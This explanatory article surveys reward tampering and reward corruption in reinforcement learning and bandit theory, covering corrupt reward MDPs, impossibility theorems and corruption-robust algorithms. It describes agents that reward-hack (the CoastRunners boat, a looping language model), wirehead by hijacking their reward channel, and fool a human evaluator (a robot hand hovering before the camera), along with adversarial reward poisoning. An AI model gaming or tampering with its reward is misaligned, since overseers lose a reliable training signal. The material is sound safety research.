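# Reward corruption as a model of reward tampering

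## Rewards, bandits, regret and tampering defined

Reward tampering occurs when a learning system interferes with the signal that its designers use to train it. Reward corruption is broader and covers any error in that signal, whether it comes from a broken sensor, a software bug, a fraudster or the system itself. Computer scientists have studied corrupted rewards mathematically, mostly in a simple setting called the bandit problem, and have proved how much a learner loses when somebody falsifies part of its data. AI safety researchers worry about tampering because a capable system might find it easier to raise the signal than to do the work. Both groups build on reinforcement learning.

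### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a system called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over time it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. If the agent is a robot that cleans a house, its *state* is the situation it is in, meaning its position and where the dirt and furniture are. Its *actions* are the moves it can make, such as driving forward or switching on the brush. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action, and learning means improving the policy.

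The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state (in some versions, to each state and action). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Many versions apply a discount factor, so that later rewards count for slightly less than earlier ones.

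Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the MDP model implicitly assumes the designer can assign rewards so that collecting the most reward amounts to completing the task. Many problems with rewards arise when that assumption fails.

### Regret in a two-armed bandit

A bandit problem is an MDP with a single state, so the learner's actions never change its situation. The learner only chooses which of K options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, to try next. Each arm gives rewards according to its own fixed probabilities, which the learner does not know, and after each pull the learner sees only that arm's reward. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a news site that picks a headline for each visitor and records whether the visitor clicks. The site has to show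 some visitors headlines it is unsure about, and it loses clicks when those headlines are poor.

Regret measures that cost. The *gap* of an arm is the difference between the best arm's mean reward and its own. Over T rounds, regret is what the best arm would have earned on average minus the mean rewards of the arms the learner actually pulled:

R(T) = μ\*·T − (μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)),

where μ\* is the best mean and a_t is the arm pulled in round t. Put more simply, each pull of a worse arm adds that arm's gap to the total.

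Suppose arm A gives one point with probability 0.7 and arm B gives one point with probability 0.3, so the gap of B is 0.4. Over 10,000 rounds, pulling A every time earns 7,000 points on average. A learner that always alternates between the arms pulls B 5,000 times, so its regret is 2,000 points and keeps growing at the same rate.

Arm elimination does far better. The learner alternates between the arms at first, keeping a running average for each and a *confidence interval* around it, a range that almost certainly contains the arm's true mean. In Slivkins's version, the interval extends √(2 ln T / n) to either side after n pulls, so it narrows as n grows. Once one arm's whole interval lies below another's, the learner drops the lower arm for good. With T = 10,000, the intervals still extend 0.43 each way after 100 pulls of each arm, and they overlap heavily. After about 460 pulls of each,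 they extend 0.2 each way. If the averages are near their true values, A's interval then runs from 0.5 to 0.9 and B's from 0.1 to 0.5, and the learner can discard B. Its regret stops growing at about 460 × 0.4, or 184 points. With unlucky averages, elimination can take roughly four times as many pulls, but hardly ever more.

If the game runs for a million rounds, the intervals have to be slightly wider, B survives for about 690 pulls, and regret comes to 276. Playing a hundred times as many rounds has increased regret by only half, because regret grows like log T. Discarding the best arm by mistake would add regret in every remaining round, so the learner must be surer before discarding an arm in a longer game. Widening the intervals in proportion to the square root of ln T makes it sure enough. The chance that any interval ever misses its true mean is then below 2/T², so small that even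 losing every round in that event would barely affect the average regret. A bad arm therefore gets a number of pulls on the order of log T divided by the gap squared. Each pull adds the gap to the regret, so the total is on the order of log T divided by the gap. Arms that are nearly as good as the best one add more regret in total because they take so many pulls to tell apart. Halving the gap in the example doubles the regret.

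The other standard algorithm, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), uses the same intervals but doesn't discard any arms. In each round it pulls the arm whose interval has the highest upper end. The upper end can be high because the arm has given high rewards or because the learner has rarely pulled it, and both are good reasons to pull it again. UCB satisfies the same regret bounds as elimination, and Slivkins notes that the logarithmic rate is the best possible up to a constant factor.

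### True and observed reward

All these calculations assume that the learner receives the right number. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. That reading is the *observed reward*, the number the robot receives. The *true reward*, the one the designers intend, is low because the robot does no cleaning in the shower. The *reward channel* consists of the sensors, the code and any human judges that turn what happened into the observed reward. The paper puts both rewards into a single model, the corrupt reward MDP, and measures regret in true reward, so the regret of the robot in the shower is about as high as it can be, even though its observed reward is at the maximum.

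Unlike ordinary noise, corruption of this sort does not average out. In the two-arm example, a faulty sensor might register a payout on 90 per cent of B's pulls when B really pays on 30 per cent. The learner then compares 0.7 for A with 0.9 for B. After about 1,840 pulls of each arm, the intervals separate and it discards A, the better arm. Over 10,000 rounds it loses about 3,260 points of true reward, against 184 with a working sensor. Its regret is only about 370 when measured in observed reward, and nothing in its data suggests a problem. More pulls, if anything, make matters worse, because B's interval narrows around the wrong number.

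### Hacking, poisoning and tampering

Observed reward can differ from true reward in several ways, and in the best-known example the reward channel works correctly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not directly for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. The game counted the targets correctly, but the designers had assumed that a high score meant a good race. Getting high observed reward in a way nobody intended is called *reward hacking*.

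In a recent replication, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version of a small grid-based boat race without telling them the goal. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, settled into stepping on and off a single reward tile, and continued after noting in its reasoning that it was oscillating. It averaged 9.43 in observed reward and 12.66 in the hidden score that stands for true reward, while a Qwen model that ran proper laps averaged 24.07 and 48.42. The looping model had therefore found more of a poor habit than a profitable loophole like the one the CoastRunners boat found.

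In *reward poisoning*, an outsider corrupts the rewards, and the learner does nothing to cause it. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives click fraud as a leading example. An advertising platform treats each advertisement as an arm and each click as a reward. A rival's bots run searches that bring up a particular advertisement but never click on it, until the platform's algorithm rates the advertisement as unpopular and shows the rival's instead. The paper measures regret using the rewards the learner receives, after the adversary's changes, so comparing its figures with those of the 2017 paper takes some care. The two measures stay close if the adversary alters little in total, but they can differ greatly if it alters a lot, as the faulty sensor on arm B shows.

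In *reward tampering*, the agent's own influence on the channel causes the error. Everitt and colleagues, in the 2021 paper, imagine an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself one, replacing its reward function with one that always returns the maximum. This is also *wireheading*, the extreme case in which the agent takes over the signal and sets it high. In a much-cited parallel from the 1950s, rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed the button that stimulated it and forgot to eat and sleep. Milder tampering may already exist. The same paper mentions the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more "likes", which would be tampering if the intended task was to serve useful content.

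The shower robot is also a case of tampering, though a somewhat awkward one. It breaks the sensor by stepping into the water, but it may have wandered in by accident and does not need to know what a sensor is. Tampering in this causal sense does not require a plan, though the more worrying versions involve one.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses "reward hacking" as the broad term and treats wireheading as one form of it, as when a game-playing agent interferes with the sensor that counts the score. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses "specification gaming" about as broadly and lists tampering among the challenges in overcoming it. The 2017 paper on corrupted channels groups the boat, the shower and the hijacked signal together as reward corruption. The 2021 paper, which has the same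 first author, reserves "tampering" for inappropriate influence on the reward process itself and excludes gaming of a reward function. A perfect cure for tampering in the 2021 sense would therefore not stop the boat from circling, even though a theorem about corruption in the 2017 sense covers that case.

### Rewards for language models

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning. The prompt is the state and the response is the action. Many methods treat each prompt as independent of the others, which makes the problem a kind of bandit (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so people compare pairs of responses and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. The reward model scores each response, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted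 probability that a person will prefer the higher-scoring one, which is about 73 per cent for a difference of one point. Developers then train the language model to raise its score, usually with a penalty for drifting far from where it started, because without one it may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In mathematics and programming, an automatic grader can replace the reward model by comparing the answer with a known solution or running tests on the code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents.

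People and programs of this kind are reward channels like any other, and an agent can sometimes influence them. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object from human feedback. Instead, it learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it looked to the human evaluator as if it were grasping the object. It seems fair to call this either gaming the evaluation or tampering with what the evaluator saw.

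In click fraud, bots click on ads whether or not the advertising algorithm benefits. The robot's sensor, however, works correctly until the robot steps into the shower. Most of the mathematics was developed for cases like click fraud. Can a theory of corrupted signals also help us understand agents that corrupt their own reward signals?

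## The view that tampering is one kind of corrupted reward

In their 2017 paper on corrupted reward channels, Everitt and colleagues argued that tampering can be treated as one kind of corrupted reward. They consider the boat that circles because its reward was carelessly specified, the robot whose sensor gets wet in the shower, and the agent that hijacks its reward signal. They also consider an agent that tries to infer what a person wants from the person's actions, but systematically misreads those actions in one situation and concludes that the situation is far more desirable than it is. In all four cases, the agent learns from a reward value that differs from the true one, though the cases have little else in common.

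The shared task is to learn to optimise true reward, at least approximately, from reward data that may be corrupt. Everitt and colleagues call this the reward corruption problem. Earlier work had concentrated on wireheading by very capable machines.

The case for a single theory is largely practical. Designers cannot list in advance every way a capable agent might tamper with its reward signal. A defence that works whatever the source of the error does not require such a list, and it covers unforeseen hijacking as well as a loose wire. Proponents also expect that as agents get better at optimising reward, they will get better at exploiting any corruption in it, accidental or not. On this view, wireheading is an extreme case of the same problem as a faulty sensor.

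### From the delusion box to the corruption function

The mathematics began with *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), which asks what an ideally intelligent agent would do if it could deliberately rewrite its own inputs. Ring and Orseau place what they call a delusion box between the world and the agent. Every observation passes through the box, which the agent programs. Formally, each action consists of an ordinary move in the world and a function d that turns the world's observation o into the observation the agent receives, d(o). At the start, d leaves observations unchanged.

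An agent built to maximise reward will program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 in every round, once it is sure enough that the box exists. Suppose it gives the box a probability p and expects an average reward of r̄ if the box exists and it leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least p per round. Ignoring it is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), because the best the agent can hope for in a world without a box is full reward. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

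p > 1/(2 − r̄).

The agent has to be about 67 per cent sure that the box is there if honest work earns 0.5, and about 91 per cent sure if honest work earns 0.9. The more honest work earns, the surer the agent has to be, but it needs to be certain only if honest work already earns the maximum.

Ring and Orseau found that other designs do little better. An agent that judges from its observations whether it has met its goal will feed itself observations that satisfy the goal. An agent built to predict its observations will feed itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, since it learns nothing from signals it wrote itself. When the environment can also alter the agent's code, the reward maximiser behaves, under some simple conditions, like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because with the box switched on it can lose reward only if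 something changes its program. Ring and Orseau support these results with arguments, and with proofs where they could, and their agents are idealisations that no computer could run.

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) modeled tampering as part of the state of the world instead of the agent's action. In their model, a judge assesses the state s and issues an inner reward, which a delusion function d_s turns into the observed reward. Their example is a chess program that gets 1 for winning and −1 for losing. If it rewires its sensor, it enters a state where d_s returns 1 whatever the result of the game. They also assumed that the reward arrives intact unless the agent deliberately interferes with it.

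The 2017 model keeps the function and drops that assumption. A corrupt reward MDP, or CRMDP, is an ordinary MDP with a finite set of states and one extra part. Its reward function R gives the true reward of each state, a value between 0 and 1. The extra part is a corruption function C, which takes a state and its true reward and returns the observed reward:

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)).

In the shower, C returns 1 whatever the true reward is. In a room where the sensor works, C returns the true reward. On the racecourse, C raises the reward along the boat's loop. Wireheading corresponds to the states in which the agent has hijacked the channel, where observed and true reward differ widely.

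The agent sees its current state and the observed reward, but never R or C. It knows only that its environment belongs to some class of possible environments. Its regret is how much less true reward it gets than a policy that knows which environment it is in, and its worst-case regret is its largest regret across the class.

### No learning without assumptions

Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, reduces the difficulty to a game with two buttons. One button pays a point, the other pays nothing, and a scorekeeper announces the result of each press. After four rounds the announcements reverse. The buttons may have swapped, or the scorekeeper may have started announcing the opposite of each result. Both explanations predict the same announcements in every later round, so further play cannot show which is correct.

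Everitt and colleagues prove the general version, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

Their proof gives every environment a mirror image. Actions have the same effects in the mirror, but the true reward of each state is 1 − R(s), and the new corruption function reverses its input before applying the old one: C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). Because the class contains all such functions, it contains the mirror too. The observed reward there is

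C⁻_s(1 − R(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)),

which is what the agent observed in the original. For a robot that can spend its time in the kitchen, the hall or the shower, the numbers might be these:

| | Kitchen | Hall | Shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, original | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 |
| True reward, mirror | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Observed reward, both | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 |

In the original house, only the shower reading is wrong. In the mirror house, the shower really is the best place to be, and the readings in the other two rooms are the reverse of the truth.

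Since the readings are the same, any policy behaves in the same way in both houses. Let G be the total true reward that it collects on average over t rounds in the original. Each round in the mirror pays 1 minus what it pays in the original, so the total there is t − G. Now let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could collect in the original. The highest possible total in the mirror is t − m, which goes to whichever policy does worst in the original. The policy's regret is therefore

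- M − G in the original, and
- (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror.

These add up to M − m whatever G is, so at least one is at least half of M − m. The proof then takes the original environment to be the one with the largest M − m in the class. That difference is the most regret any policy could suffer in the class, and every policy suffers at least half of it, either in that environment or in its mirror.

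In the example, M − m is 0.7 per round. A robot that stays in the kitchen loses nothing in the original house and 0.7 per round in the mirror. For a robot that stays in the shower, these losses are reversed. A robot that divides its time equally between the two rooms loses 0.35 per round in both houses, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

The factor of a half understates the problem when there are many options. If the robot can go straight to any of n rooms, there is some room where it spends at most 1/n of its time. The class includes an environment with the same readings in which only that room has any true reward, and in that environment the robot loses at least 1 − 1/n per round.

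The paper calls this result unsurprising, since a class containing every corruption function leaves no connection between readings and truth. It is also a worst-case result that gives the mirror house the same weight as the original. Most people would think a short circuit in the shower much more likely than a sensor that reports exact opposites everywhere else. That judgement seems right, but it draws on knowledge of showers and sensors that the robot cannot get from its rewards.

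Information from outside the channel can resolve the ambiguity. Nik Khah added one independently verified result to the button game, which is enough to establish whether the scorekeeper is honest, and asked several language models for a one-letter verdict. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, caught the lying scorekeeper every time. But when the scorekeeper was honest and nothing had changed, it judged the scorekeeper to be lying 38 per cent of the time, although it was always right when the prompt stated the answer outright. Even after correctly identifying a liar, it usually trusted the same scorekeeper about a new pair of buttons when asked in a separate prompt. An agent can therefore have the right evidence and still fail to act on it. The models had to answer without any written reasoning, so newer models that can reason before answering may well do better.

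### Limited corruption and an agent that wants the true reward

To get beyond the impossibility result, Everitt and colleagues assume that corruption is limited. In some *safe* states, such as the laboratory where the designers built the robot, the readings are always correct. The remaining states are risky, but at most q of them are corrupt. They rejected the alternative assumption that no reading is far from the truth, because all their examples violate it. The shower reading, for instance, can be wrong by the full width of the scale.

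The problem of indistinguishable worlds remains even under limits of this kind. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) describes two environments, each with one state and one action, in which an adversary supplies a random fraction ε of the rewards. Their true average rewards differ by on the order of √ε, but the observed rewards have the same distribution, so no estimation method can tell the environments apart. Because the unavoidable error scales with √ε, reducing the corrupted share from 4 per cent to 1 per cent only halves it.

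Everitt and colleagues also make the environment easy, so that a failure cannot be explained by the difficulty of the task. The agent never gets trapped and can stay in any state it likes. Good states are also common. At least half of the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least 90 per cent have 0.1 or more, and so on. They concede that agents can rarely stay wherever they like outside bandits and toy problems.

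They then consider two Bayesian agents, which assign a probability to every environment in the class and update these probabilities as readings come in. One chooses the policy with the highest expected observed reward. The other chooses the policy with the highest expected *true* reward and treats the readings only as evidence, so it would avoid the shower if it thought that the reading there was false. Their Theorem 16 shows that, in some classes of easy environments with limited corruption, both agents still have a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per round, where n is the number of risky states. This is the highest possible regret, because true rewards in the construction run from 1/n to 1.

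Suppose the robot can reach any of ten rooms in one step. The rooms have readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and at most two readings are wrong. The agent that maximises observed reward settles in the room that reads 1.0. The other agent visits every room and then also settles in one, because further visits only repeat the same readings. It might avoid perfect scores and choose the room that reads 0.9. But the class also contains an environment with the same ten readings in which that room has a true reward of 0.1 and the room that reads 0.1 has a true reward of 1. Only two readings are wrong there, and good rooms are still plentiful. Because the agent observes the same readings in this environment, it stays in the room that reads 0.9 and loses 0.9 per round for ever.

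The same construction works against whichever room the agent prefers. With a hundred rooms, 98 readings can be correct and the loss is still 0.99. The theorem requires that, in at least one environment, the agent's initial beliefs lead it to a single favourite after it has seen all the readings. Nearly all possible initial beliefs meet this condition, though some very evenly spread ones may not.

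The second agent has the right aim but lacks the information to act on it. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in that state. If the sensor fails in one room, the agent gets the same false reading each time it returns to check. Safe states, such as a laboratory where the sensor is accurate, do not help, because readings there give no information about other rooms. The paper proposes decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one room while it is in another, and quantilisation, which picks at random among the rooms that look good.

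Theorem 16 is weaker evidence about typical cases than about the worst case. The second agent is built to do as well as possible on average according to its own beliefs, so if those beliefs are sensible, the environments that ruin it are ones that sensible people would consider unlikely. The construction also needs two errors in opposite directions. An inflated reading at the top closely resembles the shower example, but it is harder to see why the best room in the house would have the lowest reading. But this second error matters less than it may seem, because an agent in the room with the 1.0 reading would still lose 0.8 per round if only that reading were false.

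The failure is easy to reproduce in an agent that maximises observed reward. Everitt and colleagues ran Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a grid of 25 tiles. Four tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. After a million steps, the algorithm's average observed reward was 0.92 and its average true reward was 0.009. It spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, leaving mainly when exploration forced a random move.

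Agents that learn by watching people have a similar weakness. Some researchers argued at the time that such an agent has no incentive to corrupt observations it treats only as evidence. Everitt and colleagues respond with a two-room example. In one of the rooms, the agent always perceives the person as trying to stay, and the person leaves half the time. Two explanations fit the data equally well. The person may want to stay and often fail, or may want to leave and often fail, with the agent misperceiving every attempt. An agent that thinks misperception unlikely will choose the first explanation, and if it is wrong, it will stay in the wrong room indefinitely. This example was harder to construct than the ordinary case, and Everitt and colleagues accept that such agents may be less vulnerable in practice.

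### Accident and motive

All these agents fail out of ignorance. Everitt and Hutter's 2016 paper had described an agent that fails for a different reason. It too treats reward as evidence about what it should want, but it takes that evidence at face value. Suppose the chess program thinks losing is twice as likely to be bad (worth −1) as good (worth 1), and it can either lose or reach a neutral position worth 0. If it loses *and* rewires its sensor to report 1, it will receive apparent proof that losing was good. It therefore values that plan at 1 and deliberately loses, choosing its evidence to suit a goal that is easier to satisfy.

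Their remedy forbids any action whose expected rewards differ from what the agent's current beliefs about its goal predict. They prove that this removes the incentive to wirehead. But their argument that the agent then learns the right goal assumes that the reward stays intact unless the agent tampers with it, which is false for a robot that corrupts its reward by accidentally entering a shower.

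A CRMDP describes both the blundering robot and the scheming chess program as agents that go to a state where C returns a false number. Everitt and colleagues note that the source of the corruption makes no difference in the standard model, which is why their results apply so widely. This also means that the model leaves out who caused the corruption and why. Two robots that take the same path into the shower have the same regret, even if one slipped and the other knew what the water would do to its sensor. They would presumably behave differently once somebody waterproofed the sensor, since only the second robot has a reason to look for another way to corrupt its reward.

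The corruption function is also fixed, so a given state always corrupts the reward in the same way. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the function changes over time and the agent can influence it, and they give Ring and Orseau's delusion box as an example. The model therefore fits the delusion box least well, even though that case started this line of work. The model can be made to fit by including the sensor's condition in the state, so that "kitchen, sensor intact" and "kitchen, sensor rewired" become two separate states. But if the robot can rewire its sensor to read 1 everywhere, every room has a corrupt version. Half of all states are then corrupt, which violates the assumption that only a few are.

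A year later, two of the five authors, Everitt and Hutter (2018), separated the cases again. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, they sorted these failures by source and used causal diagrams to trace what the agent can influence.

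## The view that a learner can be built to withstand limited corruption

Bandit researchers usually leave aside where a false reward comes from. They quantify the total falsification and prove how a learner's loss grows with it. Their results are far more encouraging than Theorem 16 of the 2017 paper, in which two wrong readings could permanently ruin an agent's performance. Much of the difference comes from how they count errors. A room whose sensor always reads wrong is a single corrupt state in a CRMDP, but in a bandit problem its error adds to the total every round.

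### A budget for the adversary

Lykouris and colleagues, who gave click fraud as their leading example, describe a game between a learner and an adversary. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner settles on a probability for each arm.
2. Every arm produces a true reward between 0 and 1.
3. The adversary, which knows these rewards, the learner's probabilities and everything that happened in earlier rounds, replaces any of the rewards with other numbers between 0 and 1.
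4. The learner draws an arm and sees only that arm's reward, as altered.

The corruption in a round is the largest change the adversary makes to any arm's reward. The corruption budget C, which the learner usually does not know, caps the sum of these amounts over the whole game. If the adversary changes one arm's reward from 1 to 0 and another's from 0.2 to 0.5, the round uses 1 unit of the budget, even if the learner pulls a third arm. As C grows from zero to T, the problem changes from an ordinary bandit into one where the adversary can dictate every reward, as *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (2021) points out.

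This adversary is weak in that it must choose its corruption before the learner draws an arm. A strong adversary, which sees the draw first, can do more damage with the same budget. The restriction protects only a learner that chooses at random, because the adversary can predict the next arm if the learner follows a fixed rotation.

### How a hundred false rewards defeat arm elimination

Arm elimination pulls the arms in a fixed rotation. In the earlier example, arm A pays out with probability 0.7 and arm B with probability 0.3, over 10,000 rounds. Suppose the adversary cancels every payout from A and adds one whenever B fails to pay out. The learner then sees an average of 0 for A and 1 for B. After 74 pulls of each arm, the confidence intervals extend just under 0.5 each way and no longer overlap, so the learner discards A.

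The adversary has now altered about 104 rewards and can stop, because the learner will pull B in all of the remaining 9,852 rounds. The learner's regret is about 3,970 points, and the maximum in this game is 4,000.

In a game of a million rounds, the same attack takes 111 pulls of each arm and about 155 altered rewards, and the learner loses nearly 400,000 points. The adversary needs to alter so few rewards because elimination relies on its first O(log T) rounds, a number that grows no faster than log T, and never returns to an arm it has discarded. Lykouris and colleagues note that UCB has much the same weakness, because it also bases most of its decisions on a short early phase.

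### Wider intervals

An adversary with a budget of C can move the average of n pulls by at most C/n. Lykouris and colleagues therefore add C/n to each side of the confidence interval. With the same high probability as before, the true mean then stays inside the interval whatever the adversary does, so the learner never discards the best arm.

Suppose the designers allow for C = 104 in the game of 10,000 rounds. If nobody attacks and the averages are near their true values, the learner discards B after about 1,290 pulls of each arm, and its regret is about 520 points, compared with 184 for ordinary elimination. If the adversary uses its whole budget to make the arms look alike, B survives for about 1,650 pulls and the regret is about 660 points, a sixth of what the same budget caused for the unprotected learner.

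The extra regret is on the order of C. The added width C/n becomes small compared with the gap after a number of pulls proportional to C divided by the gap. Each of those pulls adds regret equal to the gap, so the gap cancels out of the total.

But the designers have to know C, or at least an upper limit on it, and the protection can lower the learner's score even when nobody attacks. If they cautiously allowed for C = 1,000, the intervals would still overlap after 5,000 pulls of each arm. The learner would alternate between the arms until the end of the game and lose 2,000 points on uncorrupted data.

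### A slow learner as a check

To lose less reward when the data are uncorrupted, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of arm elimination together. In each round, the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. The fast copy uses ordinary confidence intervals. The slow copy uses only the rewards from its own rounds, and because the adversary has to act before the learner picks a copy, only about 1/C of the corruption affects those rewards. This amount is at most 1 on average, however large C is, and below 8 with 99 per cent probability, so the slow copy needs only slightly wider intervals to withstand it.

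When the slow copy discards an arm, the fast copy must discard it too. Suppose an adversary has caused the fast copy to discard A. The fast copy keeps pulling B until the slow copy, working from nearly uncorrupted data, discards B. The fast copy then has no arms left, so the learner falls back on A, which the slow copy has kept.

With honest data, this arrangement loses only about twice as many points as ordinary elimination, but it recovers slowly from an attack. If the slow copy needs 1,000 turns to discard B and gets one turn in every 100 rounds, the mistake lasts for about 100,000 rounds. At 0.4 points a round, the learner loses 40,000 points, or 400 for every point of corruption.

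If nobody knows C, the learner can run about log T copies at different speeds. A game of a million rounds needs 20. Copy number 7 gets a turn in one round out of 128, copy number 10 in one out of 1,024, and so on, halving each time. Whatever C turns out to be, one of the copies runs at close to the right speed for it. A copy that discards an arm removes it from all the faster copies as well. The regret is then at most on the order of

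(1 + KC) · log² T · S,

where S is the sum of 1/gap over all the worse arms. With honest data, this is worse than ordinary elimination by a factor of log T, which is the price of running so many copies. With corrupted data, KC multiplies everything else.

### Forgetting old data

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) gives an algorithm in which the regret from corruption is added to the ordinary regret instead of multiplying it. Part of the idea appears in the special case where the adversary attacks only in the first C rounds. The learner can run standard elimination and restart it from scratch at rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Every stage that begins after the attack uses only uncorrupted data, and the first such stage begins no later than about round 2C. The learner therefore loses on the order of C, up to logarithmic terms,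 without being told when the attack ended.

Their general algorithm, BARBAR (the last three letters stand for "Bad Arms get Recourse"), works in epochs, each roughly four times as long as the one before. At the end of an epoch, it uses only that epoch's rewards to estimate every arm's gap. In the next epoch, it pulls the arms in random order, each a number of times proportional to 1/(estimated gap)². An arm that looks 0.1 worse than the best therefore gets 25 times as many pulls as one that looks 0.5 worse. BARBAR never discards an arm, so even the worst-looking one gets some pulls.

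An adversary can still make A look bad by falsifying the rewards for a whole epoch. But BARBAR still pulls A a few times in the next epoch, and if those rewards are unaltered, its estimate of A recovers. To prevent this, the adversary has to falsify the next epoch too, which takes about four times as much corruption. Misleading BARBAR for most of a long game therefore takes an amount of corruption proportional to the length of the game, whereas 155 altered rewards in a million rounds are enough to defeat arm elimination.

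Corruption in one epoch still affects later epochs slightly, because the estimates from each epoch determine how many pulls each arm gets in the next, and so how accurate the next estimates are. In the proof, the effect of old corruption on the estimated gaps shrinks by a factor of eight with each epoch. The epochs grow by a factor of four, so the damage halves each time, and the total is a fixed multiple of the damage in the first epoch after the attack. With high probability, BARBAR's regret is at most a constant times KC, plus roughly the usual sum of log T divided by each gap.

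Gupta and colleagues calculate how much corruption their algorithm tolerates when every gap is √(K/T), the hardest case for a learner with honest data. With K = 10 and T = 1,000,000, the gaps are about 0.003 and the best achievable regret is on the order of √(KT), or about 3,160 points. The term KC matches this when C = √(T/K), or about 316. Up to constants and logarithms, an adversary can therefore falsify about 316 rewards in a million without noticeably increasing regret. For the layered algorithm, the bound is already ten times 3,160 when C is 1.

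The guarantee matters little in this example, because with gaps of 0.003 a learner that pulled a wrong arm in every round would lose only 3,160 points. It matters more when the gaps are large. If nine of the ten arms are 0.4 worse than the best, a learner that the adversary permanently fools loses about 400,000 points, while a budget of 316 still adds only on the order of 3,160 to BARBAR's regret.

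The paper's constants are large, however. With them and a permitted failure rate of 1 per cent, BARBAR's first epoch would take about 123,000 of the million rounds, and the algorithm would pull all ten arms about equally often throughout that epoch. The theorem shows how regret grows with C and T, but it is a poor guide to how much a learner would lose in a particular game of this size.

The factor K in KC reflects a real weakness in BARBAR. Suppose one arm always pays 1 and the others always pay 0, and the adversary sets the good arm to 0 for a whole epoch. All the arms then look equally good, so BARBAR pulls them equally often in the next epoch. That epoch becomes about K times as long as it would otherwise be, and each of the K − 1 bad arms gets about C pulls.

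*Simple Combinatorial Algorithms for Combinatorial Bandits* (2021) removes the factor by limiting how small an estimated gap can become, so that corruption cannot lengthen the next epoch as much. Hu and Chen's BARBAT algorithm, from *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025), fixes the length of every epoch in advance and gives all the remaining pulls to the arm that looked best in the previous epoch.

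### The loss that no learner can avoid

Lykouris and colleagues use an example with two arms to show that some loss proportional to C is inevitable. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but the adversary makes them look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can do no better than guess during those rounds, so it picks the wrong arm half the time and loses C/2 on average.

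Gupta and colleagues give a variant in which the learner loses twice as much. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary swaps the two rewards with probability one half. The arms again look identical, and the learner loses C on average for an expected corruption of C. Knowing C would not help the learner in either example.

### Clean and corrupted regret

These losses are *clean* regret, which is measured in true reward. *Corrupted* regret compares what the learner received with what the best single arm would have yielded after the adversary's changes. Suppose the adversary swaps the two arms' rewards in half of 1,000 rounds, and the learner always pulls the arm whose true reward is zero. After the swaps, each arm yields about 500 points, so the learner's corrupted regret is about zero, even though its clean regret is 1,000.

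EXP3, a standard algorithm for bandits in which an adversary sets every reward, keeps its corrupted regret on the order of √T no matter how much corruption there is. Gupta and colleagues explain that it can still lose heavily on the uncorrupted rounds, because gains on the corrupted ones offset those losses.

In tampering, gains in corrupted reward are the problem. The robot in the shower has very low corrupted regret, and only its clean regret reflects the dirty house. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) makes a similar distinction. Corrupted regret is suitable if the corruption changes the outcomes themselves, as when a forecaster's predictions get worse. If the corruption changes only what the learner observes, clean regret seems the right measure.

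The choice of measure also explains an apparent disagreement about how fast regret grows. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, proved that their algorithm's regret is on the order of

R + √(C·R),

where R is the usual regret without corruption. Ito proved that no bandit algorithm can do much better than this in general. For R = 100 and C = 10,000 the formula gives 1,100, yet the two-arm example forces a loss of at least 5,000.

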